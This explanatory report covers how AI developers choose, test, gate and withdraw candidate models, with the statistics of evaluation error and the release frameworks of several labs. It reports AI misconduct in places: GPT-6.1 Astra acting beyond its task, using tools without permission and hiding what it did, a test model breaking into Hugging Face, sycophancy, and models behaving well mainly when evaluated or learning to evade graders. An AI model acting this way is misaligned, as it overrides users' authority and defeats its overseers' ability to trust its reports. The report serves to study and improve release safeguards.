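# How AI developers choose which candidate models to release, hold back and retire

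## How a developer comes to choose among candidate models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually train several versions, compare them on tests, release one and put the rest aside. They later update or withdraw the released model, so they have to make this choice repeatedly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in the year after its launch in May 2024.

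A *candidate model* is a trained model that its developer is considering for release. Most candidates are closely related. Those that share a base model and differ only in later training or settings are *variants*.

### Where the variants come from

A *base model* is the product of the first and longest stage of training. The developer has a neural network predict each next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that began with 7.1 trillion tokens, continued with about 100 billion more that emphasized science and reasoning, and then had two further stages that increased how much text the model can take in at once.

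A base model continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. OpenAI describes the usual sequence. First, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers to a prompt, a *reward signal* rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The reward signal can be anything that yields a rating, from an automatic check of a sum to a user's thumbs-up. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its written rules for model behaviour. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model.

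A developer can mix the training data in different proportions, change its order, reweight the reward signals or stop training sooner, and theory gives little guidance on which choice is best, so developers try several. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports evaluating candidate runs to choose the fine-tuning mixture for an open model for mathematics and web search. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, tried several orderings of the data midway through training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that they kept the third ordering for the model with one billion weights and combined the results of several orderings for two larger models.

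A single training run yields many candidates because developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, as training goes on. Chang, Zhang and Wu examined 75 fine-tuning runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints, in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. Developers can create more candidates by averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which is called *merging*. The released version of *PAN 2* (2026), a model that simulates environments, is 70% one checkpoint and 30% another. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists evaluating and merging candidates as a separate stage of training.

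OpenAI also does a looser kind of merging, in which it tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one updated model. The combined model is a new candidate, and it may not perform well even if each change did well on its own.

A developer can have many candidates to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena (then Chatbot Arena) before releasing Llama 4. Arena is a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers.

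### What a developer can do with a candidate

The simplest decision is to discard a candidate. A developer can discard all of them and keep the model already in service, which is included in every comparison. It can also keep a candidate's general design, change the data or the reward signals, then retrain and test again. A more cautious way to approve a candidate is to release it first to some users, either a small random share or volunteers who opt in to an early "alpha" phase. The developer may then release it to everyone.

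Two more decisions concern models already in use. A *rollback* replaces a released model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Retirement withdraws a model, usually once a successor is available, and is meant to be permanent. A developer can do either only if it controls the computers that run the model. A company that publishes weights for download can stop recommending a version, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

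### Training and selection

Training changes a model's weights, whereas selection only determines which candidates the developer keeps. This distinction matters when a developer uses the same test for both purposes.

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 90% of the models a developer trains are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims the developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change in the weights can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. If the developer trains the model to pass, gradient descent will probably find that change, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. The developer could instead use the test only after training and discard every model that fails. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass,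 as would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the remaining models would be aligned.

The 50% follows from the arithmetic, while the 10% is a judgement about how training tends to behave. The benefit of selection shrinks quickly as the test gets worse. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A further weakness is that real developers use the last round's scores to decide what to try next, instead of drawing models at random until one passes. Information from the test therefore leaks back into training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another essay, warns that developers who keep finding the same fault may end up training against something very close to their own evaluations, and get a model that behaves well mainly when it is being evaluated.

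Selection can also favour a trait that nobody trained for on purpose. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, illustrates this with a sorting toy. The toy contains round marbles, which are all red, and square ones in other colours. Its sieve has round holes, so only red marbles fall through, although colour has no effect on whether a marble fits. Sober calls this selection *for* roundness, because roundness causes a marble to pass, and selection *of* redness, because the round marbles happen to be red. Similarly, if a developer picks the variant with the best mathematics score, and the training data that raised the score also made its answers long-winded, users get long-winded answers that no one wanted or tested for.

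A trait can also raise the score directly while the developer believes it is measuring something else. OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so a developer that picks candidates by thumbs-up ratings may select for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This seems more worrying than the long-winded variant, because a developer can remove a passenger trait by finding a candidate that scores well without it, whereas flattery will keep appearing in the top-scoring candidates as long as it raises ratings.

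*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) quantifies a version of this problem. Each simulated model had a set of traits, and each trait had two values: how well it did on an alignment test and how much good it did in the world. Models that tested well contributed more to the next generation. When the two values were unrelated, the share of traits that tested well but did harm rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35%. The final share was lower the more closely the two values matched, and with a perfect match it was zero from the start, because no trait could then test well and do harm. The average test score at the end hardly differed across these settings, so a developer watching only the score could not have told a useful test from a useless one. The traits were generated at random rather than taken from actual models, so the percentages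 are not forecasts, but the score's failure to reveal the problem does not depend on their exact size.

### Three conditions for selection

Darwin compared natural selection with the work of breeders, who create new kinds of dogs, pigeons and cattle by choosing which animals reproduce (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). A developer choosing among variants is more like a breeder than like nature. Repeated choices of this kind have a lasting effect on a population only if three conditions hold. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) lists them: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to share their parents' success. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so his argument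 does not depend on genes.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the three conditions to AI systems in general and argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish systems. The case inside a single developer is much narrower: candidates vary, the developer scores them to decide which go forward, and the winners become the starting point for the next round.

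Candidate models clearly vary, though within limits. Variants of one base model share most of their training, and the developer deliberately introduced most of the differences between them, whereas mutations in nature arise without anyone intending them.

Selection by score can be extreme, since one candidate may reach every user and the others none. But people still make the final decision and can overrule a score. It is also unclear how much this selection matters compared with training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, and lists discarding and replacing models after deployment among the pressures that could become more relevant.

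Retention is the condition that needs the most care. It is straightforward between the stages of one model's training, because the next stage starts from the chosen candidate's weights. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes picking one late checkpoint and starting the training on longer texts from it. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the base model that went on to further training was a merge of checkpoints. Retention can be less direct from one release to the next. Each of OpenAI's updates involves new post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the base stage). OpenAI says this post-training starts from a base model, so the new version may not build on the last release's weights.

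Much of the resemblance between a model and its successors then comes from data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 partly on text that earlier versions of Llama 3 had generated. Meta also trained a multilingual side branch and used it to collect better annotations in languages other than English, so a model can influence its successors without passing on any weights. In *ALMA* (2024), a training method that needs few human labels, later rounds restart from the base model, but their training data include the answers that a judge model picked as best in all earlier rounds. Developers can also carry over recipes, as the ZGCM-1 team did when it took a data mixture from its candidate runs. Hendrycks counts all of this as retention, even for a model trained from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked.

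Hendrycks's condition is easy to meet, since any similarity between generations is enough. Lewontin's version requires a correlation in fitness, meaning that the successors of better candidates must themselves tend to be better. That correlation is missing when candidates win by luck, because they have no advantage to pass on.

### Mean, standard deviation and random error

A test score depends partly on luck. For example, five variants might each answer 400 questions drawn at random from a large bank.

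| Candidate | Score (%) | Distance from mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 79 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 81 | +1 | 1 |
| E | 83 | +3 | 9 |

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number, here 80. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. To find it, average the squared distances (20 ÷ 5 = 4) and take the square root, which gives 2 points. Candidate E therefore lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. (Statisticians who treat the five as a sample from a larger group divide by 4 instead of 5 and get about 2.2 points.)

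*Random error* is the part of a score that comes from chance, here from which questions a candidate happened to get. A candidate able to answer 80% of the whole bank will seldom get exactly 320 out of 400. Over many random sets of 400 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 points, which is as large as the spread in the table. Five equally good candidates could easily have produced these scores, so E's lead is weak evidence that E is better. Halving the standard deviation to 1 point takes four times as many questions, or 1,600.

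In practice, developers usually test every candidate on the same questions. This removes some of the luck, since a hard batch lowers all the scores, but the models' answers and human graders' judgements still vary by chance. The reviewers who compared three merged versions of PAN 2 put the released one first, 17.7 rating points ahead of its nearest rival. The 95% interval for that lead ran from −34.1 to 90.8, so the comparison did not settle which was better. Chang, Wu and Zhang found something similar in 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on roughly 300 questions beat keeping the last checkpoint by 0.01 percentage points on fresh questions, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

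### The usual order of tests

Developers generally run the cheapest tests first and expose users to a candidate only late in the process. *Offline evaluations*, which use stored prompts or tasks and no live users, come early. Staff then do *hands-on testing*, in which they talk to a candidate and judge its behaviour. Safety evaluations check for dangerous abilities and harmful answers, and some act as *launch gates*, standards that a candidate must meet regardless of its other scores. A candidate may then go into an *A/B test*, which gives different variants to randomly assigned groups of users and compares what the groups do. Some developers also enter private variants on public sites such as Arena. The stages overlap, and their order differs between companies. After a full release, staff continue to monitor usage and complaints, and what they find can still lead to a rollback.

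## Internal evaluations and hands-on testing

Developers eliminate most candidates before any user sees them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one case in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, and users saw only the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations.

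Offline scores strongly influence which model is released, because A/B tests compare only the candidates that survive this early cut. A version that was slightly worse at coding but much better at telling users when they were wrong could drop out before any user talked to it.

### OpenAI's review process

In May 2025 OpenAI described how it reviews a candidate model that combines separately tested changes. Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to users. Experienced model designers also talk to each candidate in "vibe checks", judging it partly by taste and partly by the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour.

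Safety evaluations could block a release, but at that time they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact), though it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. A candidate that still looked like an improvement went to a small A/B test.

OpenAI lists hands-on testing before the A/B test, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the decisive vibe check after it. The two stages may have overlapped. The order matters because testers who raise concerns after a good A/B result are objecting to a model that everyone has already seen perform well.

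OpenAI did not disclose how many candidates it usually starts with, how many questions its tests contain, how much weight each score gets, or how large a lead a candidate needs. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of tests it uses but cannot reconstruct how it reached a decision.

### What Google and Anthropic have disclosed

Google divides its tests by who runs them. The team building a model runs *development evaluations* throughout training to track its progress. A separate group runs *assurance evaluations* to inform the release decision, and under Google's guidance for developers, only high-level findings from these go back into training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report, adds that this group withholds its prompts from the developers and reports to a review council. Outside groups also tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks, but not the final candidate.

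Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also lists red teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Specialists from outside the development team do some of it and automated systems do the rest. The card does not explain how Google chose this model over other candidates.

Developers may also disclose evaluation results late. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, although a spokesperson said the model had gone through development and assurance evaluations. *EvalCards* (2025) reports that the earlier announcement of Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned a safety review but gave no concrete findings and did not name the benchmarks.

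Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, using several snapshots from different points in training and the final release candidate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, covers an alignment assessment before internal deployment, reports from pilot use and an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

### How an offline evaluation produces a score

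Every offline evaluation needs a *grader*, which turns each answer into a number. For arithmetic, the grader can be a program that compares the answer with a stored one, and for code, it can be a program that runs tests. Open-ended answers need to be graded by a person or another language model following written instructions. The candidate's score is the average over all the prompts.

The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the random error in that average. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

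√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and 80% correct, the result is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose that a second candidate scores 81%. The error of the gap depends on whether the two candidates tend to miss the same questions, which a *correlation* measures on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions gives these results for a one-point lead:

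| Correlation between the candidates' answers | Standard error of the gap (points) | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −3.9 to +5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −2.5 to +4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 to +2.6 |

All three intervals include zero, so the test cannot show which candidate is better, even if they are very alike. A one-point lead on 500 questions is five questions. The candidates might get that gap by disagreeing on 25 questions, with the leader right on 15 of them and its rival on 10. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives at least 15 heads about 21% of the time.

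Miller also shows how to calculate in advance how many questions an evaluation needs. In his example, a developer needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Detecting a one-point difference under the same assumptions takes nine times as many, or roughly 8,700.

Asking a model each question several times makes its score more precise, up to a point. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the score's variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

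The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Evaluations often omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

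Counting wins across several tests can also mislead. Miller describes two hypothetical models, Galleon and Dreadnought, that a company is considering for deployment. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, because that test has 5,000 questions. Of the two tests Dreadnought wins, one has 164 questions and the other repeats the same 250 questions in different languages.

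A developer can still use offline scores to drop a candidate that trails by ten points. The scores are harder to rely on at the cut-off, where the last candidate to go through and the first to be left out may differ by less than the error in their scores.

### Leaked questions, biased graders and reused tests

The standard error covers only luck. Other faults push scores in one direction, and adding questions does not remove them.

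If test questions leak into the training data, a candidate can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a candidate can solve 80% of the kind of question used in a 500-question test, but has memorized 50 of the answers. Its expected score is 82%, and the extra two points exceed the standard error. Leaks can also change how variants rank, because their training data may contain different numbers of leaked questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, in which cryptographic checks keep an outside evaluator's prompts hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator. This protects outside tests, but the developer still has to keep its own test questions out of the training data.

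A common bias in model graders is to favor long answers. A longer answer has more chances to mention whatever the grading instructions ask for, and it can look more thorough without being more correct. A variant that writes longer answers may therefore score slightly higher on every question, and adding more questions only makes its false lead look more certain. Developers can check for this bias by comparing answers of similar length or by having people regrade a sample.

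Pushing models to write less can lower the quality of their work, since some of the length is useful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction the company added to make Claude Code, its programming tool, less wordy. The instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and set a tighter limit on text between actions. Several weeks of internal testing and a chosen set of evaluations showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the change on April 16, 2026. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on April 20. Although this change was to the model's instructions and not its weights, a narrow set of tests can miss problems in a candidate model in the same way.

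Graders that look for rare faults raise many false alarms. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the apparent safety losses flagged by automated tests and found them to be overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, staff would see 100 real problems and 198 false alarms. Two equally safe candidates could also get different scores because the style of one sets off the grader more often.

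Reusing a test skews scores more slowly, as each round of results influences the next training recipe. Over many rounds, the candidates come to suit those particular questions and that grader's habits, even if no test question enters the training data. Google's separate group and withheld prompts partly protect against this, but developers can learn something about the test even from high-level findings. New questions help more, but scores on them can't be compared with old scores. Google DeepMind updates its test sets and warns that the results are not comparable with those in earlier model cards. A developer that does this has to run the old model on the new test to compare it with the new model.

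### Replaying real conversations

A candidate may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce this problem and to cover more of what users do. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this and removes identifying information and the old model's last response. The candidate writes a new response, and automated graders search the results for known and new faults. OpenAI can then compare the predicted rate of each fault with the rate it finds after release.

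The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its predictions before release. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so OpenAI might have predicted a rate of 15 in 100,000 for a fault whose true rate was 10. The largest errors were about tenfold. For faults whose rate changed substantially with a new model, the method gave better predictions than the difficult prompts that OpenAI was using for launch decisions.

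GPT-5.2 also labelled the replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did actual traffic (5.1% compared with 5.4%). It labelled nearly 100% of items from traditional evaluations as tests.

This method looks like a real improvement for common faults, partly because each release shows whether the forecast was right. It cannot be expected to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may not resemble what people will ask of a more capable model. OpenAI also replaces only a single response, so the method can miss faults that develop over several exchanges between the user and the model.

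### What hands-on testing can notice

A tester talking to a candidate model can follow up on an odd reply, or disagree to see whether the model gives in, and so find faults that nobody has written a test for. Personality faults are especially hard to catch one answer at a time. A single compliment may be harmless, for example, but a tester will notice if every reply contains one.

People are much worse at finding rare faults. If 20 testers each hold 50 conversations, they will almost certainly see a fault that occurs in 1 in 20 conversations, but they have less than a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000.

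Staff may also be using a different product from the public. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change with a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff. An unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version.

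Developers tend to overrule hands-on testers because the testers report impressions. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the A/B test had responded well. Developers can compare a model's score with the last release's score, but "slightly off" has no scale, and testers may disagree about its cause. However, an A/B test that measures very precisely whether users like a model may not measure the fault that worries the testers at all.

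Numbers can also make a trade-off look more settled than it is. In Anthropic's internal tests, a lower reasoning setting made Claude Code slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company made that setting the default in March 2026 but reversed the change in April after users said they preferred intelligence to speed.

### Whether staff judgement should stop a release

The argument for letting testers stop a release is that a needless delay only keeps users on the existing model a little longer, whereas ignoring a correct warning gives everyone a faulty model. Suppose a bad release does ten times as much harm as a needless delay. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the testers have more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, even if that means most of their objections turn out to be wrong.

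However, a veto lets a small group impose its taste on a product with hundreds of millions of users. Testers may just be attached to the old model's manner, and engineers can't act on an objection that nobody can state precisely. The GPT-4o warning is famous because the release went badly, whereas a warning before a successful release would probably never become public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether testers are right often enough to meet the 1 in 11 threshold, or any other.

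After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. It did not say who would make that decision or how many testers would have to object.

A temporary hold seems better than either a permanent veto or advice that managers can ignore, because it gives staff time to test the complaint. If testers find a candidate too flattering, for example, the developer could show 20 colleagues who have not heard the complaint unlabelled conversations from the old and new models, and ask which model flatters more. If the models were equally flattering, 15 or more colleagues would pick the new one only about 2% of the time. Some complaints can't be tested this way, so someone has to decide on the impression alone. For a routine update with modest benefits, waiting is probably the better choice. The case for waiting is weaker when the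 update fixes a serious fault in the model already in service, because delay also harms people.

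## Safety and alignment tests that can stop a release

A launch gate applies a set standard, so it leaves less to staff judgement than a hold based on impressions. Suppose a gate blocks any model that hides its mistakes from users in more than 2% of tasks. A candidate that hides them in 8% fails, even if it solves 95% of coding problems and its best rival solves 70%. A weighted score would let the coding result make up for the dishonesty.

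People still choose the standard and decide whether a candidate has met it. How reliably a test blocks a candidate that falls short depends on who makes those decisions and who can overrule them.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk enough. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those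 should be, so its rule was to halt further development until it had.

OpenAI therefore judges a model's abilities and safeguards together. A model that could help a novice make a weapon can still be released if OpenAI is satisfied that the model refuses such requests and that monitoring would catch people who get around the refusals.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it runs on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can accept them or ask for a deeper study. The group also judges the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board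 can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release, and leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The main checks on leadership are the board and the written record of the group's reasoning, which employees can ask to see in summary.

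This check applies to every new frontier model, but to an update of an existing model only if its abilities grow unexpectedly, so most updates never go through it. It doesn't cover behaviour problems such as sycophancy, though OpenAI separately promised in 2025 to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets newer legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also adds the risks of harmful manipulation and of loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures lower the risk to that level.

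The newer framework has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. For manipulation, it relies more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand, so little in that area can stop a release. The newer framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for how the company makes deployment decisions, and OpenAI (2026) said when publishing the newer one that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

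In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused work on Astra and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checks made only at public release cannot prevent this kind of harm. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

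### How Anthropic's rules compare

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in numbered claims that, for example, the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also describes a review before staff start using a model. OpenAI's framework has some rules for internal use too, but its High threshold mainly restricts public release. After the Hugging Face breach, reviewing models before internal use looks like the better design.

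Anthropic's thresholds can change, as OpenAI's can. The August report lists changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the documentation for Anthropic's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition. In one exercise, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological research. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that this result did not cross the higher biology threshold but asks what estimate would have crossed it.

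He did object to Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that AI was already making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

His complaint about the missing number seems right, and it also applies to OpenAI, which sets warning scores in advance but makes the final determination by "holistic judgment". If nobody says beforehand which result would count as a failure, each model can be a little more capable than the last without any of them being judged to have failed. Some judgement is still useful, because a fixed score on a flawed test would stop harmless models and pass dangerous ones.

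### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which could do more complex work without human help. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. The company confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

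Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "laziness", and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that it had become more persistent in completing tasks.

According to the Journal's account, summarized in Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, GPT-6.1 Astra used outside tools and services and did things its task did not call for, without asking permission. It also tried to hide what it had and had not done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that the tests found more deception in the model than in its predecessor.

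These faults are worse together than apart, because a false report may keep the user from ever learning that the assistant overstepped, and so from undoing any of the damage.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it told users about its work. She added that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but applies "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. That seems to imply a lower bar for internal use, so OpenAI may still use a model in-house if it fails the tests for release.

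Neither statement gives a numerical threshold, and the decision may not have been strictly pass or fail. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI needed to balance the model's persistence against its unauthorized behaviour, which sounds more like a trade-off. The two traits may also be hard to separate. An assistant that keeps trying when its first approach fails will finish more tasks, but it will probably also find more ways to do them that nobody approved. If this guess about the cause is right, OpenAI could not simply remove the unauthorized behaviour and keep the persistence.

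The outcome is still what a release gate should produce, because a more capable candidate did not replace the model already in service. It is one of the few public cases in which alignment tests stopped a finished model from a leading developer. Giving up the launch was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. But the decision tested the company's resolve less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and customers were not waiting for a replacement. The industry was also under pressure. OpenAI's chief executive had joined calls for slower AI development that month, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump.

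Reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for three stages: sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

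Readers cannot tell from the version number whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the failed model or a new candidate. How confident they should be in its pass depends partly on which it is, and on how many other candidates failed in between.

### What happens when a developer keeps trying

Suppose a test catches a bad candidate 90% of the time. If a developer tests ten bad candidates and the results are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

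| Bad candidates tried | At least one passes if the test catches 90% | At least one passes if the test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

The test would have to catch about 99% of bad candidates to keep the risk over ten attempts at 10%, the level the developer accepted for a single attempt.

Candidates are rarely independent, however. Ten variants of one base model may all have the same fault, and the test may catch it in all of them or miss it in all of them. In that extreme case, the chance that at least one passes stays at 10%. For actual batches, the chance is probably between 10% and 65%.

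The table also assumes that every candidate is bad. The developer does not know this, but earlier failures are evidence about it. Suppose a developer thinks its training recipe is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound recipe produces only good candidates, each with a 90% chance of passing, and an unsound recipe produces only bad ones, each with a 10% chance.

| Test results | Chance that the recipe is sound |
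|---|---|
| First candidate passes | 90% |
| One fails, the next passes | 50% |
| Two fail, the third passes | 10% |

In the last row, the probability of two failures and then a pass is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for a sound recipe and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for an unsound one. The first figure is 10% of their sum. The candidate that passes has the same test result in all three rows, but by the last row the developer should strongly doubt it. A developer that publishes only the pass leaves out the most important evidence, which is the earlier failures. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks commits the company to publishing how many candidates failed.

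Adding more tests that can stop a release makes it more likely that a good candidate will be blocked by mistake. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a good candidate 5% of the time, a good candidate has only a 36% chance of passing them all. Staff will then see many false failures and get used to trying again.

### Revising a model until it passes

When a model fails a test, developers usually look at what went wrong, change something and test again, rather than repeat the same training recipe. This can be much better than relying on random differences between runs, because the change may remove the fault. It can also be worse, because the developer is now steering towards whatever scores well on the test.

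If a model leaves unauthorized actions out of its reports, a developer could collect the cases it failed, write honest reports for them and train the model on those reports. The model might become more honest in general, as the developer intended. It might instead learn to be honest only about the kinds of action that appear in the test, or to word its reports so that the grader misses omissions. The model would pass the test in all three cases, so the developer couldn't use the result to distinguish between them.

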